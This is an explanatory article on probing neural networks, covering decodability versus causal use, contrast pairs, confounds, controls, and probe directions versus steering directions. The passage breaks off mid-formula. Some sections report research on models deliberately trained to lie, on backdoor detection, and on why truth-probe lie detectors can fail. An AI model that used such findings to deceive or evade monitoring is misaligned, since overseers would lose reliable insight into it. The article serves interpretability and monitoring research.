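# Testing whether a neural network uses what a probe finds: contrastive and hierarchical methods

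## What a probe shows and what it leaves open

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property of an input from a neural network's internal state, while keeping the network fixed. For example, a probe might predict whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If it does well on sentences it wasn't trained on, the internal state carries that information. This doesn't show whether the network uses the information when it produces a verb. To test that, researchers need to change the internal state and observe what happens to the output.

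A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers, or vector, into another. The vector computed at one layer for a given input is called an activation, or internal state. Language models handle text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a separate activation for each token position at each layer. Most of them are transformers, in which each layer computes an update from the vectors at the token positions and adds it to them. The running sum across layers is called the residual stream. Any statement about an activation must therefore specify its site, which consists of a layer, a token position, and sometimes a component within the layer, such as one attention head (a part that moves information between token positions).

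*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) divides a network in two at the site being probed. The upstream system turns the input into an activation, and the downstream system turns that activation into an output. A probe tests what information the upstream system put into the activation, so it can't show whether the downstream system uses that information.

### A network with two numbers

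A very small network makes the difference easy to check by hand. Its input has a concept c and an unrelated feature u, each equal to +1 or −1. Its state is h = (c + 0.5u, 2c). It outputs the first coordinate of h, and the sign of that output is its answer.

| c | u | State h | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (1.5, 2) | 1.5 | + |
| +1 | −1 | (0.5, 2) | 0.5 | + |
| −1 | +1 | (−0.5, −2) | −0.5 | − |
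| −1 | −1 | (−1.5, −2) | −1.5 | − |

The answer matches c on all four inputs. The second coordinate also matches c. It is 2 whenever c is +1 and −2 whenever c is −1, so knowing it is enough to know c. But the network does not use it. Changing (1.5, 2) to (1.5, −2) or (1.5, 900) leaves the output at 1.5.

### The linear probe and its score

The ordinary probe is linear. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives its general form as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where fitting sets W and b to minimise prediction error on labelled examples and g converts the raw score into a prediction. For a property with two values, the probe computes a weighted sum, w·h + b, and predicts one value if the sum is positive and the other if it is negative. The weights w define a direction in activation space.

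Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, report two arguments for linear probes. A classification network must make its classes linearly separable by its last layer, and a simple probe is less able to memorise the labels. The first argument is weaker for the middle layers, where nothing requires the network to represent a property linearly, and some researchers prefer nonlinear probes for that reason.

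Researchers score the probe on held-out examples, usually by accuracy. Accuracy alone is hard to interpret. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, asks whether an accuracy of 87.8 is high or low, and the answer depends on the baseline. One baseline is always guessing the most common label. Another is the same probe fitted to a copy of the network with random weights, from which probes can often extract a surprising amount.

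The score can also be interpreted using information theory. The information that an activation h carries about a property Z is I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), the uncertainty about Z before observing h minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. This formula does not include the network's output. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss (a penalty that grows when it gives the true label a low probability) cannot fall below H(Z | h), so h must carry at least H(Z) minus that loss in information about Z. In the toy network, the uncertainty about c is one bit if its two values are equally common, and the second coordinate carries the whole bit.

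Probes with w = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), both with b = 0, classify all four toy states correctly, although the network reads only the first coordinate. A fitting procedure that favours wide gaps would lean towards the second, because states with opposite values of c are 4 apart on that coordinate and can be as little as 1 apart on the first.

### Three ways in which high accuracy misleads

A probe's score may partly reflect what the probe computes, not what the network does. Suppose the property is the product c × u, which is +1 for (1.5, 2) and (−1.5, −2) and −1 for the other two states. No linear probe can get all four right, because both pairs have the same midpoint, (0, 0). A lookup table with four entries can, and could for any other labelling, even though nothing in the network computes c × u. This worry motivates control tasks, in which a probe has to learn random labels. *Latent Causal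 Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) describes the problem in terms of causal paths. A concept can raise a probe's accuracy through the data that trained the language model, through the labels that trained the probe, and through the labels in the test. Only the first path bears on what the language model learned.

The probe may also have learned a different property that correlates with the intended one. Barez and colleagues note that frequent words tend to belong to certain parts of speech, so a probe for part of speech can score well by detecting frequency. Suppose a dataset for the toy network contains only inputs on which u equals c. The only states are then (1.5, 2) and (−1.5, −2), and a probe for u that reads the second coordinate is right every time. On the full set of four states, it is right half the time. Held-out data does not expose the mistake if it comes from the same restricted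 source.

The probe may also be right about the property even though the network doesn't use the information, as with the second coordinate. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), who built training sets in which every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the activations of models trained on these sets.

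Something similar seems to happen in larger models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for true and false statements in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They broke the model's activations down with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Removing features that were on both lists flipped between 13 and 27 percent of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. Across five resamplings, the gap between shared and probe-only features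 was narrower, at 10.5 against 5.9 percent. A larger effect from the shared features was to be expected, because Tiwari and colleagues chose them partly for their influence on the output. The result for the probe-only features is more informative, because it shows that they had some effect on the answers, but a small one.

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) studied six sizes of the Pythia language models at eight training checkpoints. Probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 by step 1,000 in every size. (AUROC is the chance that a random positive example outscores a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing.) Yet pushing the state along the probe's direction had no more effect than pushing it along random directions in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and checkpoint, and in four of the remaining five it made the answers worse. The largest model's own answers started near chance, at 0.524, so early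 in training the probe was probably picking up something in the prompt that the model had not yet learned to use in its answers. The null results show that the direction a probe finds need not be one that moves the output, but they do not show that the models ignored the property. Adding 1,000 to the second coordinate of the toy state also does nothing, even though the toy network depends completely on c.

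### Changing the state

Ablation removes a direction, subspace or component from the activation and then runs the rest of the network. If the output depended on what was removed, it should change.

An interchange intervention runs the network on a base input but replaces part of its state with the value that part has on a source input. The output should then match the source's value of the property. Distributed alignment search trains a direction so that replacing the state along it produces this output.

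Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the state. A larger multiple should push the output further towards the property, at least until the state no longer resembles those the network normally computes.

Contrastive methods obtain their direction from contrast pairs, which are inputs that differ in one property and as little else as possible. Barez and colleagues describe how MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) paired a question about whether the assistant was doing something dangerous with the answers "yes" and "no", then subtracted the mean activation of one group from that of the other. The resulting direction detected the triggered behaviour of a model with a hidden backdoor with an AUROC above 0.99. Decodability is enough for such a monitor, because it can raise an alarm whether or not the backdoor works through that direction.

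In this literature, "hierarchical" can mean probing for nested structure, such as a sentence's grammatical tree or categories within categories. It can also mean searching a network from large parts, such as a range of layers, down to a single attention head, neuron or direction.

### Four claims about a property

A report that a model "represents" something may be making any of these claims, each of which takes more evidence than the one before:

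1. The property is decodable: a probe predicts it from the activation on new data.
2. Removing the property from the activation changes the output.
3. Swapping its value changes the output as the new value predicts.
4. The swap does so at this site, and not merely anywhere.

In the toy example, a probe can decode the second coordinate, but setting that coordinate to zero changes none of the answers. Setting the first coordinate to zero makes the output zero, which has no sign and so gives no answer.

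Removing part of a network is an imprecise test, because the network can also fail when the removal damages something general. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, found an example in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on prompts that ask it to add or subtract clock times. Ablating five attention heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, and restoring the leading head's activation over the prompt repaired 82 percent of the damage. To test whether this head carries the choice between adding and subtracting, Quirke moved its state from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The addition answer gained 1.209 nats, but the gain was 1.338 nats in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, so the head was carrying general context from the source prompt. Quirke ran the full comparison in only about 8 of 15 combinations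 of model and task and found no clean transfer in any of them, but it could still occur in heads and tasks outside that set.

Even a successful swap may reveal little about location. In the toy example, replacing the whole state (1.5, 2) with (−0.5, −2) flips the answer. Replacing only the first coordinate also flips it, while replacing only the second has no effect. The whole-state swap shows only that c passes through h, which was already known. Similarly, copying a transformer's entire final-layer state at the last token position transfers the source's next-token prediction, whatever the property is. Probe accuracy cannot replace a test of location either. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that probes did equally well across the layers of Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images, although the layers were not causally equivalent.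 In a second model, BAGEL, a probe was informative at the layer under study, but neither a single direction nor a larger subspace gave a selective effect there.

Other papers divide these claims slightly differently. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which separates association, intervention and counterfactuals about a single case. In this framework, a probe for refusal supports the claim that refusal is decodable from a layer. An intervention supports the claim that changing that layer changes refusal under the tested conditions, but it does not identify the refusal mechanism. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes six levels, from a feature that is statistically present to an account that predicts interventions outside the data behind it, and warns that the levels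 do not form a chain of logical implications. Neither do the four claims. Removing the information a probe finds can leave the output unchanged because the network uses a second copy, so a null result does not prove that the property goes unused.

### From diagnostic classifiers to causal tests

Belinkov traces probing to 2015, when Köhn, and separately Gupta and colleagues, trained classifiers on word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word. Others soon did the same with the hidden states of translation systems and the layers of image classifiers. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2018) used the name "diagnostic classifiers" in a study of how recurrent and recursive networks process hierarchical structure. They warned that a complex probe might infer features that the network does not use, but optimistically expected a linear probe to avoid this problem.

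In the same year, Giulianelli and colleagues tested this with a probe for the grammatical number shared by subject and verb. They used the probe's gradients to adjust a language model's states as it ran. This barely changed the model's general performance but improved it on sentences designed to test agreement, and they concluded that probes can find features that a network uses. Elazar and colleagues (2021) instead deleted properties from the state, a method they named amnesic probing. Deleting a property that was easy to probe did not always hurt the model's performance much. The two findings are compatible because probes sometimes find what the network uses, but a good probe score is not enough to tell when they have.

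Harding's proposal takes three conditions on representation from the philosophy of cognitive science and attaches a test to each. *Information* holds if a successful probe exists. *Use* holds if the output gets worse after an intervention that lowers every plausible probe's confidence about the property without affecting probes for any other property. *Misrepresentation* requires that the activation could carry the wrong value. If moving the activation towards the true value improves the output, that indicates an actual error. In Harding's hypothetical example, the language model BERT rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, shifting the activation towards "noun" should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

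The second toy coordinate, taken by itself, meets the information condition but not the use condition. The first coordinate meets both, and it can also misrepresent c. If we write −0.5 into it on an input where c is +1, the network answers as if c were −1.

The phrase "every plausible probe" is hard to apply to a real network. Which probes count as plausible depends on what the downstream layers can compute, and Harding does not give a full account of that. In practice, Harding suggests training many successful probes and treating them as a sample of the plausible ones, which makes representation a matter of degree.

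## Building contrast pairs and ruling out confounds

Researchers run both members of a contrast pair through the network and compare the activations at the same site. In the toy network, the pair that flips c and keeps u at +1 has the states (1.5, 2) and (−0.5, −2), which differ by (2, 4). The pair that keeps u at −1 has the states (0.5, 2) and (−1.5, −2), which also differ by (2, 4) because subtracting one member from the other cancels u.

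Without paired data, the difference between states can include the effect of u. For example, if u equals c in every input, the states with c = +1 and c = −1 differ by (3, 4), and the extra 1 in the first coordinate comes from u.

Subtraction keeps everything that changes along with c, whether or not the network uses it. In the difference (2, 4), the larger component is on the second coordinate, which the network doesn't use. The cancellation of u is exact only because c and u add in the toy state. If a third coordinate held c × u, the pair difference there would be 2u, which is +2 for one pair and −2 for the other. This term would cancel only in an average over equal numbers of both pairs.

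### Ways of writing pairs

The simplest way to build a contrast pair is to swap a word. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the speaker was "your ally" or "your rival". But the swapped words can introduce other cues. Jayabahu also wrote five pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, fitted a probe to each pair and tested it on the others. Four pairs contained opposed words such as "truth" and "falsehood", and the fifth contained no negation vocabulary. At layer 8 of the language model Gemma-2-9B, probes transferred well among the first four pairs, with a mean AUROC of 0.948, but scored 0.497 on the fifth. At layer 20, every transfer scored above 0.96. The layer-8 probes had probably learned to detect the opposed words.

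Comparing affirmative and negated statements separates the truth of a statement from its form. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the state contains t·a + t·p·b, where a and b are two directions. Subtracting the state for a false affirmative statement from the state for a true one gives 2(a + b), and the same subtraction for negated statements gives 2(a − b). Averaging the two differences gives 2a, which affirmative statements alone can't isolate. Jayabahu recounts that Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) found this kind of mixture in language models and separated its parts by adding negated statements.

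Reversing a question changes the right answer but not the facts. In another of Jayabahu's tasks, the prompt gives the lengths of two queues and defines a bit that is 1 if the first queue is shorter. Changing "fewer" to "more" in the rule flips the bit. At layers 16 and 20, a probe trained on only one version of the rule scored an AUROC of 1.000 on that version and 0.000 on the reversed one, because it had learned which queue was longer. A probe trained on both versions stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, so the answer itself was decodable only in those later layers.

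Researchers can also edit sentences that people wrote. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (Amini, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) changes the gender or number of nouns in Spanish text. Its algorithm uses the sentence's grammatical tree to find and change the words that must agree with the noun, so "el programador talentoso" becomes "la programadora talentosa". It edits gender only for nouns that denote people or animals, because a word like "puente" (bridge) has a fixed gender. The rest of the sentence stays the same, even when the result is odd, such as a man giving birth to six babies, and this breaks the usual link between a noun's gender and the subject matter around it.

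A native speaker judged 73 of 100 sampled edits to be correct. Templates, sentence frames with a slot for the changed word, avoid most such errors but cover few kinds of sentence. Amini and colleagues averaged the pair differences in each of two Spanish corpora, and the two averages pointed in similar directions. The average from translated templates pointed in a different direction. Subtracting the mean for unedited feminine nouns from the mean for unedited masculine nouns gave less stable results.

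The edited sentences also exposed a weakness in ordinary probes. These probes predicted the noun's gender from activations that summarise the whole sentence. Their accuracy was over 90 percent on the original text but only about 60 percent once the test data included the edited sentences. Faulty edits may account for some of the drop. Adding edited sentences to the training data recovered some of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the original probes had relied heavily on context.

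Some properties affect so much of a text that a small edit can't change them. For example, researchers who study whether a model distinguishes a test from real use often compare benchmark questions with casual requests, so format and purpose change together. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) varies them separately by using benchmark-style and casual versions of both tests and real requests, and matches the lengths of the casual requests and benchmark questions. A probe that detects only format then can't tell tests from real requests.

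### A case of perfect confounding

Jayabahu's main experiment concerns truth probes, which researchers have proposed as lie detectors. Jayabahu showed that the choice of fitting data can make such a probe score below chance on a model trained to deceive, so one can't conclude from that score alone that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

The experiment is a game in which a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks the model for a secret bit stated in the system prompt. The model should give an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change at random from trial to trial.

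| Speaker | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so a probe fitted only to those trials has the same labels whether the researcher calls it a truth probe or a prescribed-answer probe. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing". On rival trials, the labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for truth and for the prescribed answer must sum to one.

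The toy probe for u that read the second coordinate had the same problem, because u always equalled c in its data. On the other two states, (0.5, 2) and (−0.5, −2), it got u wrong and c right.

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied on every rival trial. At the final layer, probes fitted to ally trials had a mean AUROC of 0.006 for truth on held-out rival trials, over three training runs. The prescribed answer on rival trials was always false, so the same probes scored 0.994 for that answer. The truth was still decodable, since probes fitted to a mixture of ally and rival trials, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 for truth in all three runs.

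The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels, because the mixed data had about 700 examples, the ally data had about 350, and Jayabahu ran no comparison with equal numbers. Training on mixed data also requires labelled examples of deception, which someone monitoring a model that has never been caught may not have. And because the prompt states the secret bit, the mixed probe might only be detecting a copy of it from the prompt. The queue task makes that less likely, since a mixed probe still reached 1.000 there even though the prompt never states the bit. However, the model lied on only about half of the rival trials in that task.

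When two properties are perfectly aliased, a probe may follow either one. Two other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and probes fitted on their ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth on rival trials. Jayabahu also compared two probes on Llama-3.1-8B, each fitted under a different system prompt. Both correctly classified every held-out ally trial under the first prompt. On the same rival trials, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986, a difference that testing on more ally trials would not have exposed.

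### Keeping pairs together when splitting the data

Both members of a pair should go into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise, a test example has a near-copy in the training set with the opposite label. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports a probe that scored 0.244 at one layer, well below chance, when the split separated pairs, and 0.56 when it kept them together.

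Leakage between training and test data can also raise the score. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes a probe that predicted which of two replies people preferred from the difference between their activations. The data included each difference and its negative, with opposite labels. A linear probe that has memorised the label for a training vector will usually give the opposite label to its negative, so it will usually be right when the negative is in the test set. Accuracy was 84.5 percent with a random split and between 56.5 and 61.5 percent when both members of each pair were in the same split, depending on which activations the probe used and how the text was cut to length.

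Sometimes the split makes little difference. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), keeping all variants of a problem on the same side of the split changed the AUROC by at most 0.003 in each of five models. But researchers can't know this without checking, even if they have balanced the data for topic or length. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports a dataset of web homepages in which balancing topics removed the topic confound but not the leakage between training and test data.

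Answers to the same question are not independent, which also affects error bars. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) therefore splits its data by question and resamples whole questions when it computes confidence intervals. It also scores each pair of candidate answers in both orders. An earlier version always showed the preferred candidate first at test time, and the scorer had learned to pick whichever came first.

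### Random and shuffled labels

Belinkov describes the control tasks of Hewitt and Liang (2019), which give each word type a random label. The word keeps that label wherever it appears, so a probe can succeed on new sentences only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, and they find that linear probes tend to be more selective than nonlinear ones. (For interventions, selectivity instead means how little they change properties other than the target.) It's less clear how to build a control task for properties of whole sentences, because sentences seldom repeat.

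A lookup table has zero selectivity on the four toy states, because it can fit any labels. The linear probe does little better, since it can fit 14 of the 16 possible labellings, all except c × u and its reverse. Four examples are too few for the control to be informative.

Selectivity also depends on how easy the labels are to guess. *Refit the Probe* (2026) probed small networks trained on formal tasks and, as a control, moved each sequence's labels as a block to another sequence. For parity, which has two labels, real accuracy was about 1.00 and control accuracy about 0.50. For a six-label task that composes reorderings of three items, a transformer's real accuracy was 0.938 and control accuracy about 0.18. Comparing selectivity across tasks can therefore mislead, since the second probe is more selective despite being less accurate.

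Shuffling the labels over the whole dataset tests whether the fitting procedure can produce a good score even when the labels no longer match the activations. Researchers have to treat the shuffled probe exactly as they treat the real one, so if they report the real probe's best layer, they should compare it with the best shuffled layer. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes for whether a model's medical answers were correct had a mean AUROC of 0.488 with shuffled labels, but up to 0.622 at the best layer. The real probes scored between 0.710 and 0.770.

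A full shuffle also destroys any link between the labels and the question. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in eight of ten attempts and another in two of ten. A probe that detects only which question is easier will predict correctness fairly well. Shuffling labels within each question preserves these counts, so this probe would keep its score, while a probe that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones would lose its advantage over the first.

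*Learning to Read Out* (2026) applies the same idea to word categories in the language model Pythia-160M. It shuffles labels only among tokens with similar frequency, length and other surface features. With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the real probe has to beat every shuffled one to pass the usual threshold of 0.05.

### Surface facts as the baseline

The remaining control gives a classifier surface features of the input instead of the network's activations. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses fragments of three to five characters from the text. If this classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's score doesn't show that the network has computed anything beyond those features.

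Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, applied this control to conflicts between instructions. They built 41 pairs of incompatible constraints, such as replying in JSON or in plain prose. They tested each pair with one constraint in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, then swapped the two. They probed Llama-3.1-8B just before it answered to predict which instruction it would follow. The best probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes) of 0.97. With permuted labels, accuracy fell to between 0.494 and 0.498.

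The score of 0.97 is 47 points above chance, but the relevant gain is 17 points, because a classifier given only the constraint pair, the style of each message and which constraint was in the system prompt reached 0.80. Chance is too low a baseline because it assumes no knowledge of the input, and every activation contains information about the input. The model follows the system prompt much more often for some constraints than for others, so knowing the constraint makes the outcome much easier to predict. Permuting the labels can't reveal this confound, because it also breaks the link between the constraint and the outcome.

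Even 0.80 may be too low a baseline. The classifier didn't know which of 50 tasks the user had asked for. It also added up a separate weight for each fact, so it couldn't learn that the order of the constraints matters for one pair and not for another. A better surface classifier might remove some of the 17-point gap. The probes for Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b beat the same kind of baseline by 20 and 16 points.

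Collecting the two classes in different ways can also create surface cues. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* reports that the AUC of a probe on captions fell from 0.996 to 0.730 after the text of both classes was formatted the same way.

### Why a controlled probe may still read something unused

Together, these controls can provide strong evidence that a probe reads the intended property rather than one of the alternatives the researchers tested. They can't show that the network uses the property, because none of them changes the network's state. For example, a probe on the second toy coordinate reads c and ignores u, so it would still do well on a better-balanced dataset, even though the network doesn't use that coordinate.

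Amini and colleagues found that changing a noun from masculine to feminine made the model RoBERTa more likely to predict "hermosa" (beautiful) as its adjective. This shows that the noun's gender affects the prediction, but it doesn't identify which activations matter, because the edit changes activations throughout the network.

Jayabahu tested more directly whether a model uses each probe's direction by adding that direction to the state. Jayabahu steered layer 32 of a version of Gemma-2-9B with a system prompt to deceive rivals, and measured how often the model told a rival the truth when the secret bit was 1. Varying the steering strength moved this rate between 0.161 and 0.929 with the ally-fitted direction, but only between 0.365 and 0.524 with the mixed direction, even though the mixed probe read the truth better. In the model trained to lie, the mixed direction made at most 2 of 1,000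 answers truthful.

The larger effect doesn't show that the ally-fitted direction represents truth. Jayabahu added the same push on every trial. A push towards answering "1" would make the model more truthful whenever the bit was 1, even if the network didn't use a representation of truth. In the queue task, where the model sometimes told the truth for both values of the bit, the ally-fitted direction generally raised truthfulness for one value and lowered it for the other, as a general preference for one answer would.

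Balp-Straffon and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they steered Llama-3.1-8B towards the system prompt on four of their conflicts. They measured compliance among coherent answers only. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it from 0.132 to 0.156, while the average of four directions, each from a probe fitted to one conflict, raised it to 0.530.

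## Fitting a direction to labelled pairs

With a set of labelled pairs, a researcher can look for either the direction that best separates the two classes or the direction in which the network's state moves when the property changes. These usually differ. A probe's weights give the separating direction, so a probe that detects the right property can still give the wrong direction for changing it.

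### Separating the classes and moving between them

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, define two directions for contrast pairs. Let x⁺ and x⁻ be the two states of a pair, measured from the mean of all states. Predicting the property requires the separating normal n, which is perpendicular to a plane that has x⁺ on one side and x⁻ on the other, so n·x⁺ and n·x⁻ have opposite signs. Changing the property in the state requires the direction of change t, along which x⁻ has to move to reach x⁺, so x⁺ = x⁻ + αt, where the number α can vary from pair to pair.

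Many planes separate the two members of each pair. In Schouten and Bloem's ideal case, the two members are also equally far from the plane, so the plane's normal n is perpendicular to every sum x⁺ + x⁻. The direction t is parallel to every difference x⁺ − x⁻. Both n and t are easy to find in the toy network, whose mean state is (0, 0).

| u | x⁺ | x⁻ | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | (1.5, 2) | (−0.5, −2) | (1, 0) | (2, 4) |
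| −1 | (0.5, 2) | (−1.5, −2) | (−1, 0) | (2, 4) |

The only direction perpendicular to both sums is n = (0, 1). Both differences point along (1, 2), so the unit vector in their direction is t = (1, 2)/√5. The angle between n and t is about 27 degrees.

The sums contain whatever the members of a pair share, which here is u. A good separator's output can't depend on u, and u moves the state along (1, 0), so n has no component in that direction. If u instead moved the state along (2, −1), which is perpendicular to (1, 2), the sums would lie along (2, −1) and n would equal t. Balancing the dataset doesn't make n and t equal. In the toy network, c and u are already independent over the four inputs, but n and t still differ because c and u move the state in directions that aren't perpendicular.

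Moving the state along n changes only the second coordinate, which the network doesn't use. Moving (1.5, 2) by (−2, −4), back along t, gives (−0.5, −2) and flips the answer, even though four-fifths of t's squared length is on that unused coordinate. A successful push along t therefore doesn't show that the network reads t, since this toy network reads (1, 0).

### Filters and patterns

Neuroimaging researchers had already described this problem. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a filter from a pattern. A filter is a set of weights that extracts a signal from several measurement channels, such as the electrodes of an EEG recording. A pattern lists how strongly the signal appears in each channel. A filter is enough for a brain-computer interface, but a surgeon trying to locate a brain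 function needs the pattern.

In their simplest example, one channel records a signal plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, x₁ = s + d, and another records only the disturbance, x₂ = d. The filter (1, −1) recovers s exactly. Its weights have equal magnitude, although x₂ contains no signal. The pattern, which gives the signal's strength in each channel, is (1, 0).

A channel with no signal can even get the larger weight. In another example, the two classes have means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The class label has a correlation of 0.83 with the first channel and 0.04 with the second. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, because the second channel helps cancel the noise in the first. The classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the label.

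Haufe and colleagues also show how to turn a filter into a pattern. If w is the filter and Σ is the covariance matrix of the channels, the pattern is

a = Σw / Var(w·x).

In the toy network, the coordinates have variances 1.25 and 4 and covariance 2. The filter w = (0, 0.5) recovers c exactly. Since c has variance 1, the pattern is Σw = (1, 2), which is the direction of change.

The same holds for any least-squares probe with two equally common classes, coded +1 and −1. Least squares sets w = Σ⁻¹Cov(x, y), where y is the class, so Σw = Cov(x, y). With this coding, the covariance is half the difference between the class means, so the probe's pattern is the difference in means, up to length.

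The filter w and its pattern have the same direction when w is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix Σ, so that Σw is a multiple of w. Uncorrelated channels, the condition Haufe and colleagues give, don't guarantee this for a single signal. For example, if two uncorrelated channels have variances 1 and 4, the filter (1, 1) has a pattern along (1, 4).

*Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) applied the distinction to deep networks and noted that the disturbance largely determines the direction of a linear model's weights. Measurements in language models fit this. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares the weights, pattern and difference in means for 150 probes, which cover 25 tasks at three layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The pattern and the difference in means had a median cosine similarity (1 for identical directions,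 0 for perpendicular ones) of 0.99 in both models. The weights and the pattern had a median similarity of only 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen. The weights also varied more across five fits on different parts of the data. Their least similar pair had a median similarity of 0.82 in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the pattern and the difference in means.

Probe weights can still work for steering. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) gives examples in which adding them to the state changed a model's description of an image as expected. The formula for the pattern helps explain this, because it implies that w·a = 1, so a push along the filter always moves the state at least slightly along the pattern. How much this changes the output depends on which directions the later layers use. The toy filter has a cosine similarity of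 0.89 to the direction of change, but pushing along it does not change the output.

### What each method optimises

Methods for fitting a direction optimise different things, so they give different directions even on the same four states.

| Method | What it optimises | Direction in the toy network |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Closeness of one vector to all the pair differences | (1, 2) |
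| Least squares | Squared error in predicting the label | (0, 1) |
| Ridge regression | Squared error plus λ times the squared length of the weights | Between (0, 1) and (1, 2) |
| Logistic regression | Probability given to the correct label | Tends to (1, 4) |

The difference in means is the average of the pair differences, so it needs no training. It is the vector with the smallest total squared distance to those differences. It does not account for how widely the states vary within each class.

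Least squares does take that variation into account, which can help when the data are confounded. Suppose u equals c on three-quarters of the toy inputs. The difference in means becomes (2.5, 4), because it now includes some of the effect of u. Least squares still gives (0, 1), because c is still half the second coordinate.

Logistic regression turns the weighted sum into a probability and maximises the probability of the correct labels. When a plane can separate the classes perfectly, scaling up the separating weights always improves the fit, so without a penalty on their size the weights never converge. Under gradient descent, their direction still tends towards the one with the widest gap between the classes. In the toy network this is (1, 4), with a gap of √17, or about 4.12, compared with 4 along (0, 1).

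Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights to least squares. In the toy example, its weights w solve (Σ + kI)w = (1, 2), where k is the penalty λ divided by the number of examples, I is the identity matrix and (1, 2) is the covariance of the state with c. The solution is proportional to (k, 0.5 + 2k), which points along n when k is zero and turns towards t as k grows.

The effect on the network changes too. Suppose we replace the component of the state (1.5, 2) along the fitted direction with that of (−0.5, −2). With k = 0, the output stays at 1.5. It falls to 0.1 with k = 0.5 and to about −0.16 with k = 1, which flips the answer. As the penalty grows very large, the output approaches −0.5, which is the output for (−0.5, −2).

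*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses a related family of directions, given by continuum regression. The method chooses the unit vector v that maximises R²V^γ, where R² is the squared correlation between v·h and the label, and V is the variance of v·h. With γ = 0, it maximises R² alone, which gives the least-squares direction. With γ = 1, the product is proportional to the squared covariance between v·h and the label, so the result is the difference in means. As γ tends to infinity, the result approaches the direction of greatest variance, regardless of the label.

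Fel and colleagues tested this family on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs. They made the type of bird match the background in every training photograph. They then trained classifiers on the fixed activations of an image model, penalising each classifier for relying on an estimated background direction, and measured accuracy on the worst-scoring combination of bird and background. The least-squares direction gave an accuracy of about 61 percent for a linear classifier and 63 percent for a nonlinear one, while the difference in means gave above 94 percent for both. Accuracy stayed about the same for γ between 1 and 2, then fell as the direction turned towards variation unrelated to the background.

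Fel and colleagues suggest that the least-squares direction falls on coordinates that vary little, so the classifier can still use background information in other coordinates despite the penalty. They tested what a new classifier learns to use, not what an existing network already uses.

### Why least squares favours quiet directions

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how least squares can end up on such coordinates. They describe the activations using principal components, which are perpendicular directions whose coordinates are uncorrelated across the dataset. For one component, let zⱼ be the coordinate of example j and fⱼ its target value, both with their means subtracted. Because the coordinates are uncorrelated, each weight can be found separately by minimising

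Σⱼ(wzⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw².

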